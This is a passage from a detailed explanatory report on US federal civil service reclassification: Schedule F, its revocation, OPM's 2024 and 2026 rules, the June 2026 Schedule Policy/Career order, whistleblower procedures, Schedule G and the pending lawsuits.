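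This uncertainty makes it hard to say how many people Schedule F would eventually have covered. Many of GAO's interviewees thought agencies could have listed hundreds of thousands. In a comment on the Biden administration's later rule, Sherk estimated 2 to 3 percent of the federal workforce, or roughly 50,000 people. OPM replied that another part of his comment implied that up to 10 percent of jobs, about 250,000, might fit the definition.

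Some agencies wanted the new schedule for practical reasons. The boundary commission, which applies water and border treaties with Mexico, hoped to hire faster for remote offices where recruitment was difficult, remove poor performers without a long process, and have staff whom its commissioner trusted to carry out decisions. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, did not know whether the order would outlast the change of president, and expected their employees to be upset if they heard of a petition.

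No agency moved anyone into Schedule F. After OPM approved OMB's list, the office that handled OMB's personnel records had to notify supervisors and update each employee's file. It did not finish because it was busy preparing for the new administration, and on January 20, after the inauguration, OMB's new leaders told it to stop. GAO found that no conversions took place, although American Oversight, a watchdog group that sued for the same records, has described them as details of conversions that "took place". *Breaking down the lawsuits challenging "Schedule Policy/Career"*, by Federal Worker Rights, reports that when the Treasury employees' union sued over the order, one of the government's defences was that nobody had been moved.

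OPM had not written any regulations for Schedule F either, because it first wanted to see what problems agencies had. It was still considering basic questions, such as whether people would keep their competitive status after a move and whether they would have to serve a new probationary period.

### Biden's revocation

Biden revoked the Schedule F order on January 22, 2021, his third day in office, through the White House's *Executive Order Protecting the Federal Workforce* (2021), numbered 14003. He borrowed the wording of section 3302 to call Schedule F "unnecessary to the conditions of good administration". He told agencies to drop their lists and OPM to stop processing petitions immediately. He could do this without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or a court ruling.

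In the same document, Biden also revoked a 2018 order in which Trump had tried to speed up dismissals. But OPM had already turned parts of that policy into a regulation, published five days before Trump signed the Schedule F order. Biden could not cancel the regulation immediately, so he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind such measures "as soon as practicable", where necessary by publishing new proposals for public comment. Schedule F had no regulation behind it, so its revocation took effect immediately.

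### The 2024 rule

Biden's order did not stop a later president from reviving Schedule F, and several people GAO interviewed for its 2022 review said that a future administration could do so. In September 2023, OPM proposed a rule to guard against this. The proposal received 4,097 comments. About two-thirds supported it, and nearly all of the opposing comments were copies of four form letters. Such counts reflect organized campaigns more than public opinion. OPM issued the final rule in April 2024, and it took effect on May 9.

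OPM left the president free to exempt jobs from competitive hiring, but it tried in three ways to prevent employees from losing their protection against dismissal.

OPM began with the exemption, defining a policy-influencing position as one of a character "exclusively associated with a noncareer political appointment", whose holder could not expect to stay beyond the administration that made the appointment. Under this definition a career job could never qualify, however much its holder influenced policy. OPM's best evidence was a House committee report on the 1990 law that extended appeal rights to most of the excepted service. The committee described the people it meant to leave out as presidential appointees and Schedule C staff, who had "little expectation of continuing employment" under a new president. The report is good evidence of what the committee intended but, as Sherk objected,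 Congress did not put that limit into the text of the law.

OPM also let employees keep the rights to notice, reply and appeal they had already earned if an agency moved them involuntarily into the excepted service or from one excepted schedule to another. They would lose those rights only by voluntarily taking a job that explicitly lacked them. OPM could cite *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), in which a federal appeals court held that employees with competitive status kept their appeal rights when moved involuntarily into the excepted service.

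The NOAA policy analyst from the earlier example would therefore have had two defences. Her job would have fallen outside the exemption because it was a career job. If a court had rejected that definition, she could still have relied on the rights she had earned over six years. A successor hired directly into the reclassified job would have had no earlier rights to keep, so the protection for existing staff would have covered fewer of those jobs as people retired or left.

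Finally, OPM set a procedure for moving jobs and gave employees a way to enforce it. An agency had to document its reasons, have its chief personnel officer certify them and, for a schedule created by the president, get written approval from OPM's director. It then had to give each affected employee 30 days' written notice that their existing rights would continue. Employees could appeal to the MSPB if the agency failed to send the notice, claimed that the move had ended their rights, or pressured them into a move that looked voluntary.

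In this appeal, the Board could order the agency to correct the notice and to follow the ordinary procedures in any later dismissal. But the rule did not provide for an order returning the job to its old schedule, and an employee could not appeal solely on the ground that the job had little to do with policy.

### Why Congress did not legislate

House Democrats had proposed the Saving the Civil Service Act soon after Trump created Schedule F. The bill would have stopped the order and returned anyone moved or dismissed under it to the competitive service. Supporters discussed adding the bill's terms to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, but the spending law Congress passed that December did not include them.

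In the next Congress, Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia introduced a similar bill, the Preventing a Patronage System Act. The House included it in its version of the defence bill for 2023, but Congress dropped it from the final text. Members brought back the Saving the Civil Service Act in the following Congress, but it expired without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Party control probably explains most of this. Republicans held the Senate in 2020, and Trump could have vetoed a bill against his own order. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022, but they had only 50 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there. Republicans then won the House. At least one senior Republican, James Lankford, did take an interest. He chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the civil service, and in December 2020 he asked for a call with Vought about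 press coverage of Schedule F. It is not clear from the briefing note for that call whether he supported or opposed the order.

A bill may also have seemed less urgent once Biden had revoked the order, because it would have guarded against something a future president might do. The Senior Executives Association argued in *SEA Reacts to GAO Report on Schedule F Implementation* that GAO's findings showed the need for Congress to act, but the Biden administration could write a rule without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

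Unions also sought protection that did not depend on Congress. The Treasury employees' union wanted its labour contracts to state the law on dismissal. Its general counsel, Julie Wilson, told reporters in 2024 that OPM regulations were preferable because some contract terms might not survive a new executive order, Federal Times reported.

Events after the 2024 election partly proved her right. On his first day back in office, Trump revived the 2020 order "with full force and effect" in the White House's *Restoring Accountability to Policy-Influencing Positions*, undoing Biden's revocation as quickly as Biden had issued it. The 2024 rule lasted longer. OPM repealed it only in February 2026, after a new proposal and another round of public comment, and no jobs moved until that June. But the Biden administration had taken more than three years to put the rule in place, and it had been in force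 for less than nine months when Trump returned.

A statute would have been harder to remove, since neither a president nor OPM can repeal one. The Civil Service Reform Act stayed in force through all these changes of policy, yet both administrations claimed to be applying it, because Congress had never defined the kind of job that section 7511 exempts. If Congress had written OPM's 2024 definition into that section, Trump could have reclassified career staff only with new legislation or a court ruling that the Constitution does not let Congress protect them.

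## The 2025 order and the 2026 rule that created Schedule Policy/Career

Trump revived Schedule F with Executive Order 14171, *Restoring Accountability to Policy-Influencing Positions Within the Federal Workforce* (2025), which reinstated the 2020 text with amendments. OPM turned the amended text into regulations in February 2026. The administration has promised throughout that the jobs will remain career jobs and that nobody may lose one for political reasons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the first reclassifications repeated that promise.

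### How the 2025 order changed the 2020 text

| Subject | 2020 order | As amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Schedule F | Schedule Policy/Career |
| Jobs in the schedule | "Positions" of a policy-influencing kind | "Career positions" of that kind |
| Hiring | Agencies need not hold competitive examinations | OPM must provide for hiring on the competitive model |
| Who places a job in the schedule | OPM, on an agency's petition | The president, on OPM's recommendation |
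| Duties that suggest a job belongs | Five listed duties | The same five, plus supervising anyone in the schedule, directly or indirectly, and any duties that OPM's director adds |
| Political support | No separate provision | Staff need not personally or politically support the president or his policies |
| Carrying out policy | No separate provision | Staff must do so faithfully, and failure is grounds for dismissal |

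OPM says it chose the new name to correct a common misperception that the 2020 order turned career jobs into political ones. That explanation has some support, because Trump deleted most of the 2020 order's passage on choosing staff more freely. The order is now mainly about dismissal.

Under the clause on supervisors, if a policy analyst belongs in the schedule, her section chief and everyone above the chief may belong in it too, up to the Senior Executive Service, which the order still excludes. OPM reasons that people who can direct a policy-influencing employee probably influence policy themselves.

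Giving the president the final choice probably makes the order easier to defend. Under the amended text the president names the jobs himself, which meets OPM's earlier objection that nobody had yet determined which jobs fitted the exception. (Agency heads still decide alone about jobs that Congress excepted by statute, although OPM has told them to leave jobs under agency-specific personnel laws where they are until it issues more guidance.)

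The change also makes a job's classification harder to contest. OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* tells agencies that employees cannot appeal being moved into the schedule and that unions cannot file a grievance over the president's choice, because he is not a party to their contracts. An agency that thinks one of its jobs no longer belongs in the schedule must petition OPM, which passes the request to the president.

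The sentences on loyalty and faithful service are meant to separate an employee's opinions from her work. Staff must implement the administration's policies "to the best of their ability, consistent with their constitutional oath", which leaves room to refuse an unlawful order. An analyst who votes against the president but carries out his decisions has done nothing wrong under this text. The text is less clear about an analyst who writes an accurate briefing that makes a policy look unwise, because her manager could call that either honest advice or a failure to implement the policy.

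### What the 2026 rule removed and kept

Trump's 2025 order restarted the 2020 order's timetable by treating the earlier order as if it had been issued the day he signed the new one. Agencies had until April 20, 2025 to send OPM their lists. OPM proposed its rule on April 23 and published the final version on February 6, 2026. The rule took effect on March 9.

Trump suspended two of the 2024 rule's three main parts on his first day, without a new rule. These were the definition that limited policy-influencing positions to political appointees and the procedure for moving jobs. He could suspend them because OPM had written both with powers that presidents delegate to it. The third part, which let employees keep their rights after an involuntary move, rested on a power that Congress had given OPM directly, so OPM had to repeal it by regulation.

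The 2026 rule repealed all three. It also confirmed the loss of the Chapter 75 and Chapter 43 procedures and of appeals to the MSPB. Anyone an agency later hires to do the same duties under the same job description starts without those protections, and the president does not have to approve the job again.

Agencies have little freedom to restore the protections voluntarily. OPM tells them not to adopt procedures that require advance notice of a dismissal, although a supervisor may choose to give it. Agencies may open their internal grievance procedures to these employees, but not in a way that undermines the goal of removing people quickly. An agency head who guaranteed scientists a month's notice and a chance to reply would therefore go against OPM's guidance.

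OPM kept merit hiring, so agencies must advertise the jobs publicly, assess applicants on job-related criteria and apply the preference for veterans. Jobs already in the excepted service, such as attorney posts, keep their previous hiring rules. Employees who had competitive status before the move keep it, so they can transfer back to a competitive-service job without competing against the public again. Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* that the ordinary layoff rules still apply and that they may not use the schedule to get around them.

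Recruiting experts may become harder. Agencies cannot offer recruitment or relocation bonuses to new hires in Schedule Policy/Career, or send staff in it on academic degree courses. Student loan repayments continue only for people who already have an agreement.

OPM estimated in its proposal that the schedule would cover about 2 percent of the federal workforce. Outlets such as FedManager and the National Law Review put the number at 50,000 employees, though 2 percent of the workforce in September 2026 would be closer to 40,000. Both figures are forecasts, and neither limits what a president may do. One commenter argued that long practice confined the exemption to about 1,600 jobs. OPM replied that Congress writes a cap when it wants one, as it did when it limited the Social Security Administration to 20 policy-influencing positions, and that section 7511 has no cap. Trump moved about 8,000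 positions in his first order under the rule, and agencies must review their jobs every year for more candidates.

### The public comments and OPM's answers

OPM counted 40,500 comments on its proposal, about ten times as many as on the Biden administration's. About 94 percent opposed it, 5 percent supported it and 1 percent were neutral or mixed. The total includes 4,940 that OPM added because some commenters said they were writing for a group; one claimed to represent 3,200 submissions. This count, like the one for the 2024 rule, is a poor guide to public opinion.

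Many critics said that OPM had not shown a problem large enough to justify the change, since its surveys mostly recorded perceptions. OPM's response included figures from the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported dismissing five, four and seven tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024, out of about 90,000 staff. In a 2024 survey, 30 percent of the department's employees said that poor performers in their unit typically stayed and continued to underperform.

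The dismissal figures leave out people who resigned under pressure, and they cover the whole department, so they do not show that policy staff are a particular problem, even though the department probably dismissed fewer employees than deserved it. OPM also said that it would defer to the president's judgement even if its own evidence had been too weak, which implies that criticism of the evidence could not have changed the outcome.

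Other critics shared OPM's 2024 view that "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating" describes only political appointees. OPM's best reply is that Congress used "policy-making" and "policy-determining" elsewhere in the 1978 Act to describe the work of senior executives, and allowed political appointees to fill no more than 10 percent of those posts. So Congress applied at least two of the four terms to career staff.

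The critics pointed in turn to later laws that use the full phrase to define a "political appointee", including one on staff evaluations at the Department of Veterans Affairs. OPM answered that each definition applies only to its own part of the law, and that Congress wrote them when presidents had used the exemption only for political appointees. OPM describes the definitions fairly, but in doing so accepts that Congress had political appointees in mind when it passed those laws.

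Commenters also found it odd that Congress would let a president dismiss a mid-level analyst at will while protecting the career executive who supervises her. OPM replied that agencies already have more control over executives, whom they can reassign at will and demote for poor performance without an outside appeal. This explains part of the difference, but a reassigned or demoted executive still has a job.

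The most important exchange for expert staff was about advisers. Several commenters said that people who draft or edit a regulation do not "make" policy, because someone else decides what it will contain. OPM compared them to factory workers, who make goods without deciding what the factory produces. On this reading, a job qualifies if it involves giving substantive policy advice, even if the adviser has no power to decide anything. OPM says it expects most government attorneys to stay outside the schedule, but the factory comparison would cover a great many of them, so the outcome depends on how presidents use the exemption.

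### Who investigates retaliation against whistleblowers

Staff in the new schedule can still report wrongdoing to the OSC, their agency's inspector general or Congress. But if their managers punish them for it, they can no longer ask the OSC to have the punishment reversed. Instead, each agency must forbid such reprisals in its own rules, a requirement that dates from the 2020 order.

OPM gave agencies until April 8, 2026 to adopt those rules and supplied a model. OPM's *Policy Template* reproduces all 14 prohibited practices, including retaliation for refusing to break the law, and warns managers that they may lose their own jobs for violating them. Agencies may choose different procedures. Under the model, a complaint proceeds as follows:

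1. The employee complains to the agency's general counsel within 15 business days of the act, or of the day when she should have known about it. She must describe the facts in detail and say what remedy she wants.
2. The general counsel decides whether and how to investigate, and chooses an "unbiased agency official" from the same office to judge the complaint.
3. The general counsel or that official issues a written decision within 60 days of the complaint, with any corrective action.
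4. The decision becomes final 15 days later, and the employee cannot seek further review. During those 15 days, the agency head or general counsel may reopen the case and decide it afresh.

When OPM announced the rule, it said that whistleblower protections were preserved and that OPM itself would review whether agencies were complying with personnel law. The model is also faster. Even the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposes the change, accepts in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that the existing route through the OSC and the MSPB can be slow and costly. OPM's critics say that MSPB judges took an average of 130 days to issue an initial decision in 2024, and OPM noted that an appeal to the full Board takes much longer.

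The main objection is that the agency accused of retaliation also judges the complaint. POGO argues that the protections will be "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement. An agency's general counsel normally advises managers on dismissals and defends them if the employee sues, so a general counsel who finds for the employee may be rejecting the office's own advice. The National Law Review makes the same criticism, though it calls the OSC only "theoretically independent". The OSC may well be less independent than its supporters would like, but it does not work for the accused manager.

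### Who could enforce the ban on political dismissals

Suppose the NOAA analyst loses her job after the reclassification and believes the real reason was her donations to the other party. Trump's order forbids firing her for that reason, and OPM's rule separately bans loyalty tests. But she cannot take her case to the MSPB or the OSC, so she needs someone else with the power to reinstate her.

Under OPM's model policy, she would complain to the general counsel of the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA. She would have to set out specific facts within three weeks, although the department would not have to tell her why it dismissed her. Even if the official who heard the case believed her, the head of the department could reopen the case and decide against her.

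Few other bodies could help her. OPM promises to oversee agencies, but its guidance describes no way for employees to complain to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces laws against discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, and the Labor Department protects people who leave a job for military service, but neither set of laws covers party affiliation. An inspector general or a congressional committee could expose what happened but could not give her the job back.

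A union contract might give some employees in the schedule more protection. OPM acknowledges in its template that those who belong to a bargaining unit may still be able to file a grievance over a dismissal, which could bring in an outside arbitrator. But OPM has also told agencies to promptly ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority whether such jobs should leave their bargaining units, and it expects many of the jobs to qualify as management.

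Her remaining option is the courts, but both the 2020 and 2025 orders state that they create no right enforceable against the government. OPM's ban on loyalty tests might be more useful to her, because courts sometimes hold agencies to their own regulations, but the *Fausto* ruling could keep such a claim out of court. The ban is also less secure than it looks, because it probably rests on the same delegated presidential powers as the parts of the 2024 rule that Trump suspended with a signature.

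Another reason to doubt the ban on political dismissals is that, on OPM's own legal reasoning, it depends on the president continuing to want it. When commenters said that the exemption covers only political appointees, OPM replied that this would make no practical difference. Even if the reclassified jobs were technically political, the president could still tell agencies to treat them as career jobs, as presidents already do with much of the Foreign Service. OPM also reads a 1994 amendment to mean that an agency can transfer someone in a policy-influencing job because of her party without breaking the statute.

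The promise about hiring is easier to check, because agencies must advertise the jobs and outsiders can see whether they do. An agency can dismiss someone in private and without stating a reason. Only the department that dismissed the analyst could find her dismissal political and reinstate her, unless a union contract still covers her or a court accepts a claim under the Constitution.

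## The June 2026 order and the jobs it changed

On June 3, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which placed the first jobs in Schedule Policy/Career. Administration officials said it affected about 8,000 employees, or roughly 0.4 percent of the federal civilian workforce. A 229-page appendix lists the jobs by agency, title and job description number. Trump declared in a single sentence that all of them were policy-influencing, and he gave no reason for any particular job.

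On June 8, Kupor (2026) told agency heads in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* that everyone in a listed job had been in the new schedule since the day Trump signed the order. Agencies had until June 10 to notify these employees, so some may have worked for a week without knowing they had lost their protection.

### Severance, bonuses and trial periods

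Trump also settled several less-noticed terms of employment, of which severance pay matters most to someone facing dismissal. Under the text in the Federal Register, career staff in the schedule can qualify for severance, unlike political appointees in Schedules C and G. They lose it if the agency gives them written notice that it is dismissing them for unacceptable performance or misconduct. People removed for misconduct under the ordinary rules also lose severance, but they can make the agency prove the charge to the MSPB, while staff in Schedule Policy/Career lose it on the agency's statement alone.

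Agencies therefore have a financial motive to cite misconduct or poor work, even though they need no reason to fire someone. OPM has supplied a sample termination notice in which they can do so, according to Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*. The employee would lose her severance before anyone outside the agency had examined the accusation. A written reason might occasionally help her, because she could try to show in court that it was false.

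Trump told each agency to set aside a separate bonus pool for staff in the schedule, and told OPM to create a presidential award for them. He presented both as rewards for outstanding work. They may also make up for some of the lost job security, although agencies must pay the bonuses under their existing powers. An official who gives unwelcome advice could now lose her bonus as well as her job.

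New hires serve no trial period, the initial stretch when an agency can more easily dismiss someone in the excepted service. A trial period would have little purpose in these jobs because the agency always keeps that power. If OPM agrees, agencies may also move people into the schedule from the government's programmes for students and recent graduates. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's description of the schedule as one for very senior officials.

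An agency cannot take a job out of the schedule by giving it a new number or moving it to another office. If the NOAA policy analyst's unit merged with another, she would remain an at-will employee.

### Why the counts differ

Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, built a dataset from the titles and numbers in the appendix and counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. As on OMB's earlier list, several people may hold the same position, so 4,800 positions can cover 8,000 employees, about 1.7 per position. Press accounts sometimes confuse positions with employees. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) gave the total as nearly 8,000 "positions".

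NOAA has "Policy Analyst" posts under five numbers in the appendix. A policy analyst there lost her protection only if her job description has one of those numbers. For the same reason, not all of the Justice Department's lawyers are now at will, even though "attorney" appears among its jobs in the appendix. The department employs more than 10,000 lawyers, as Bednar points out, which is more than the order covers across the whole government.

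Counting the positions requires some judgement. In the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports, the same number appears under three titles: senior export policy analyst, senior advisor and senior policy advisor.

The administration's figures on seniority are harder to check. According to Bednar, Kupor told reporters that 97 percent of the positions were at grade GS-15 or above. Government Executive quotes an official saying that 97 percent of the employees were. The two percentages could differ considerably, because a junior job description may cover more employees than a senior one. The appendix doesn't list grades, so outsiders cannot confirm either figure. Officials said that most of the exceptions, at grades 13 and 14, were at the Office of Management and Budget.

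### Who was moved

The Defense Department has the most positions on the list, followed by Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce. This ranking is unsurprising because these are mostly large departments. The differences are more striking relative to each agency's size or recent history. Bednar made such comparisons, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* made them for individual bureaus.

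| Agency | Positions listed | Size or recent history |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 1,608 | About a third of the whole list |
| Office of Management and Budget | 137 | 518 employees |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator | 95 | No decline in career senior executives |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 94 | Lost nearly 46 percent of its career senior executives |
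| Department of Agriculture | 81 | More than 74,000 employees |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 52 | Lost more than half of its career senior executives |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 50 | Lost 34 percent of its career senior executives |

Bednar infers from figures like OMB's that some agencies moved at least a quarter of their staff. The true share at OMB may be much higher. Its approved list in 2021 was almost the same length as the 2026 list and covered about two-thirds of its staff. If as many employees share each job description on the 2026 list, most of the agency is now at will. OMB works unusually closely with the president, which may explain part of this. Vought, who drew up the first list, is also OMB's director again.

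The Partnership for Public Service highlights the bureaus that have lost many senior executives, because the order affects the most senior career officials who remain. The bank regulator in the table does not fit the pattern, and the overlap does not prove that anyone chose which jobs to include because executives had left. But agencies with fewer executives to speak up depend more on the candour of the officials just below them.

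Many of the listed jobs involve running an agency. The Partnership counted at least 529 legal positions, 342 in budgeting and finance, and 288 in personnel management, which together make up about a quarter of the list. The largest group among them is 245 supervisory attorney advisors, and there are also 138 supervisory human resources specialists and 65 supervisory budget analysts.

At the Justice Department, the order mostly leaves out the lawyers who argue cases in court. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form* (2026) notes that the department has had trouble recruiting and keeping such lawyers. The order does include attorney advisers who help immigration judges with research and decisions. These advisers work on individual cases, where pressure from superiors would be particularly worrying.

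Scientists are also on the list. The CDC's entries include epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists. *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* (Vergano, 2026) also mentions toxicologists. The list includes a supervisory biologist at the Environmental Protection Agency, nutritionists at the Agriculture Department, and economists who assess how food safety rules would affect markets. A few entries are technology posts, including a chief data and artificial intelligence officer.

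The order also covers staff at bodies that Congress meant to be partly independent of the president. The Partnership found 452 covered positions at 13 independent boards and commissions, including a few at the MSPB itself. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, the list includes three deputy general counsels, the chief financial officer and the commission's secretary. Until the order, staff at these bodies had kept their protections even as the president tried to remove their leaders.

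### How well the jobs fit the statute

Some of the listed jobs fit the exemption in section 7511 well, if it can apply to career staff at all. Export policy analysts advise on which technologies American companies may sell abroad, and NOAA's congressional affairs specialists present the agency's views to lawmakers. Senior policy advisers at several agencies clearly do the kind of work that OPM has in mind.

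Other entries are hard to connect to public policy. The Agriculture Department's list includes a property management officer and, in its food safety service, supervisors of employee training. The Armed Forces Retirement Home's two listed jobs are its human resources officer and its chief financial officer. Bednar concludes that the list as a whole is directed much more at agencies' internal operations than at the policy work the statute describes. The Partnership likewise considers the legal, personnel and budget jobs only loosely related to policy-making.

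This criticism is stronger for some jobs than for others. A deputy general counsel who advises that one version of a rule is lawful and another is not may have more influence over the result than the analyst who drafted the rule. Budget officials can also affect policy by advising on how an agency may spend its money. Personnel managers usually have less influence, since they mainly apply rules that others have written. OPM could reply that many of them supervise people in policy jobs, or that their work is "confidential", the loosest of the statute's four terms. But if handling sensitive information were enough to qualify, the exemption would cover a large part of the government.

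A job's influence on policy also doesn't prove that its holder should be employed at will. Lawyers tell agency leaders what they may not do, budget officials can object to withholding money that Congress has told the agency to spend, and personnel managers process dismissals. The Partnership mainly worries that all of them will find it harder to refuse an improper request. That concern is more serious for employees with more influence.

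Job titles alone don't show how many of the jobs fit the schedule. An epidemiologist may draft national guidance on vaccines or may only analyse data, and Bednar could not tell from the appendix what policy work, if any, the CDC's scientists do. The agencies' own justifications would help, but the administration has not published them. They would be worth checking because OMB's arguments for some jobs in its 2020 petition were weak.

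### Why the first list was short

The list covered less than a sixth of the 50,000 employees officials had said the schedule might reach. An OPM spokesperson said in June that the administration had decided to focus on "the most senior-level career policy officials", and an official told reporters that there were no plans to add more jobs. On this account, the administration thought it needed at-will control over only the most influential officials. The omission of most courtroom lawyers suggests that it also considered the practical drawbacks.

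Bednar thinks the administration was preparing for court. Several groups had already sued over the schedule, and a main dispute is which jobs the statutory phrase covers. A list of mostly senior supervisors is easier to defend than one that includes thousands of junior analysts. If the government won on the short list, it could then add jobs less connected to policy. Bednar argues that real restraint is unlikely, given the breadth of OPM's February rule and its much higher estimate.

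His theory explains why the jobs on the list are senior better than it explains why these particular jobs were chosen. Lawyers choosing jobs to impress a judge would probably have left out the property manager and the training supervisors. Perhaps the administration cared more about grade than duties, or nobody checked each agency's entries carefully.

A simpler possibility is that agencies proposed fewer jobs than the White House wanted. In July, NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will* reported that the low number had surprised officials inside and outside government. One employee told NOTUS that their agency had received the message "we have to have more!" Government Executive drew a similar conclusion from the State Department's decision to review its staff again.

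These reports make lasting restraint the least convincing explanation. They fit either of the other two, although an administration waiting for a court ruling would have had less reason to hurry agencies in July. Still, it may have wanted a second list ready to use as soon as a court ruled in its favour.

### The search for more jobs

One of NOTUS's sources said OPM was due to send the expanded lists to the White House by the end of September. Another said OPM and the agencies were using AI to search job descriptions for suitable roles. A senior official confirmed that OPM was reviewing agencies' earlier submissions with them and looking for additional roles, but called the work "an internal planning exercise" and said a further order was not imminent. That was still a change from June, when the administration had said it had no plans for more.

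The State Department's review gives the best idea of what a wider list could include. Government Executive reported that personnel officials there were using a short questionnaire to assess jobs at grades 13 and 14, below the level of nearly everyone in the first round. Among other things, the questions ask whether the holder:

- helps to develop foreign policy, including by drafting documents with policy recommendations;
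- develops or reviews non-public memoranda, regulations or orders on foreign policy;
- represents the department's policy to Congress, OMB, foreign governments or outside organizations;
- has authority to commit the department to a policy decision.

Only a yes to the last question requires any power to make decisions. Officials who draft recommendations or review internal memos could answer yes to at least one question, and an employee said it was unclear how many yes answers would put a job in the schedule. The department also told staff to update their job descriptions to cover all their responsibilities. Since the president places job descriptions in the schedule, a fuller description could make reclassification more likely.

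The review had side effects before any job moved. One person said the department had stopped regrading thousands of jobs at these levels. Offices normally regrade a job when its responsibilities change.

In August, the Partnership for Public Service searched the government's recruitment site and found 137 advertisements for jobs that "may or will" be in Schedule Policy/Career (*Undermining independence and eroding transparency*). Many were for entry-level or mid-level posts not in the June appendix. These included airport security officers, electronics engineers, a rehabilitation counsellor for veterans, and staff who answer public requests for government records.

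Wagner (2026), in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*, treated the advertisements as a guide to the next round of conversions. They may be, but some agencies may have added a warning only to protect themselves in case a job later moved. The president decides which jobs belong in the schedule, so an agency cannot put an airport screener in it by saying so in an advertisement. The wording could still discourage applicants, who would have to assume that the job came without protection.

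By early December 2026, Trump does not appear to have signed a second order adding jobs.

### Dismissals and what the government has not disclosed

Bednar wrote in June that immediate, unexplained removals would confirm the critics' worst fears. There appear to have been no public reports of any dismissal under the new schedule in the six months that followed, which is some evidence against the prediction of a quick purge. Administration officials had said that competent staff had nothing to fear and that agencies could not use the schedule for mass layoffs.

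It is weaker evidence than it would be under the ordinary rules, because staff in the schedule cannot appeal to the MSPB, and those appeals create a record that outsiders can find. Agencies need not announce a dismissal, and an employee who leaves under threat of dismissal may be recorded as having resigned. The administration also had a reason to be cautious while the lawsuits were pending, because an obviously political dismissal would have helped the plaintiffs.

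The schedule may affect people who keep their jobs, which a count of dismissals would not show. A State Department employee told Government Executive that someone who could be removed quickly would "more carefully tailor" what they said. The employee expected colleagues to become less willing to offer advice that differed from the administration's position, but this is one person's forecast.

On July 15, 53 members of Congress, almost all of them Democrats, asked Trump for details of the reclassification. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), they requested the exact number of positions, the number of employees in each, and their grades and occupations, none of which the appendix gives. They also requested every agency's written justification. They asked whether the White House had rejected any proposals, whether the administration had a minimum target for further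 reclassifications, and whether it would pause dismissals during the litigation.

The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. They seem to have received no public reply, and as members of the minority party they could not compel one. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, wrote that the administration's "scant public documentation" made the order's scope hard to judge.

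Without the missing grades and occupations, it is hard to check even the promise to leave out the Senior Executive Service. The Partnership compared the appendix with a 2025 directory of senior government posts and found at least nine entries that matched career executive jobs by agency, office and title. Five were "Senior Advisor", a title common at many levels, so those matches may be coincidences. The other four had more specific titles, such as deputy chief human capital officer. The Partnership concluded that it had too little information to say whether the administration had kept its promise.

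### Schedule G in practice

While the administration was making some career staff easier to fire, it also added a way to hire political staff. Trump created Schedule G by executive order in July 2025 for policy-making and policy-advocating appointees, who do not need Senate confirmation. The White House said this filled a gap, since Schedule C covers only confidential or policy-determining jobs. Together, Schedules C and G use the same four terms that Trump applied to career staff in June 2026.

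Every Schedule G appointment needs White House approval, according to OPM guidance reported in FEDmanager's *Schedule G Hires Need White House Approval*. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in October that, according to a good-government group, the administration had begun using the category. OPM had not yet added Schedule G to its regulations, but it replied that Trump had established the category by order and that it had issued guidance on using it.

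The July lawmakers feared that agencies would replace reclassified career staff with political loyalists. Agencies cannot do this directly, because they must fill Schedule Policy/Career jobs on merit and may not use Schedule G for career positions. But an agency could dismiss a career adviser without giving a reason, leave her post vacant without abolishing it, and hire a Schedule G appointee to advise on the same subjects.

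## The lawsuits against reclassification

By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful, and none appears to have ruled since. Three lawsuits were still open. The plaintiffs in a fourth had withdrawn it to join one of the others.

| Case | Court and judge | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* | District of Columbia, Jia Cobb | Government asked for dismissal on October 7, 2026 |
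| *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* | Maryland, Paula Xinis | Request to file a new complaint pending since March 2026 |
| *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* | District of Columbia, Jia Cobb | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
| *Government Accountability Project v. Office of Personnel Management* | District of Columbia, Paul Friedman | Government filed its last written argument for dismissal on November 6, 2026 |

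### Why the cases have moved slowly

The Treasury employees' union first sued in 2020, days after Trump created Schedule F. According to CRS, the union dropped that case after Biden revoked the order, so the court never decided it. The union sued again on the day Trump returned to office, and the other groups followed within three weeks.

In April 2025 the government asked the courts to dismiss two of the new cases as premature. It argued that the policy might never affect the plaintiffs, according to *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public database of court records. OPM proposed its rule a day later, which gave both sides a reason to wait for the final version. According to the Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, Cobb refused to let the union delay its case indefinitely but later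 agreed to a pause and set a date for a progress report.

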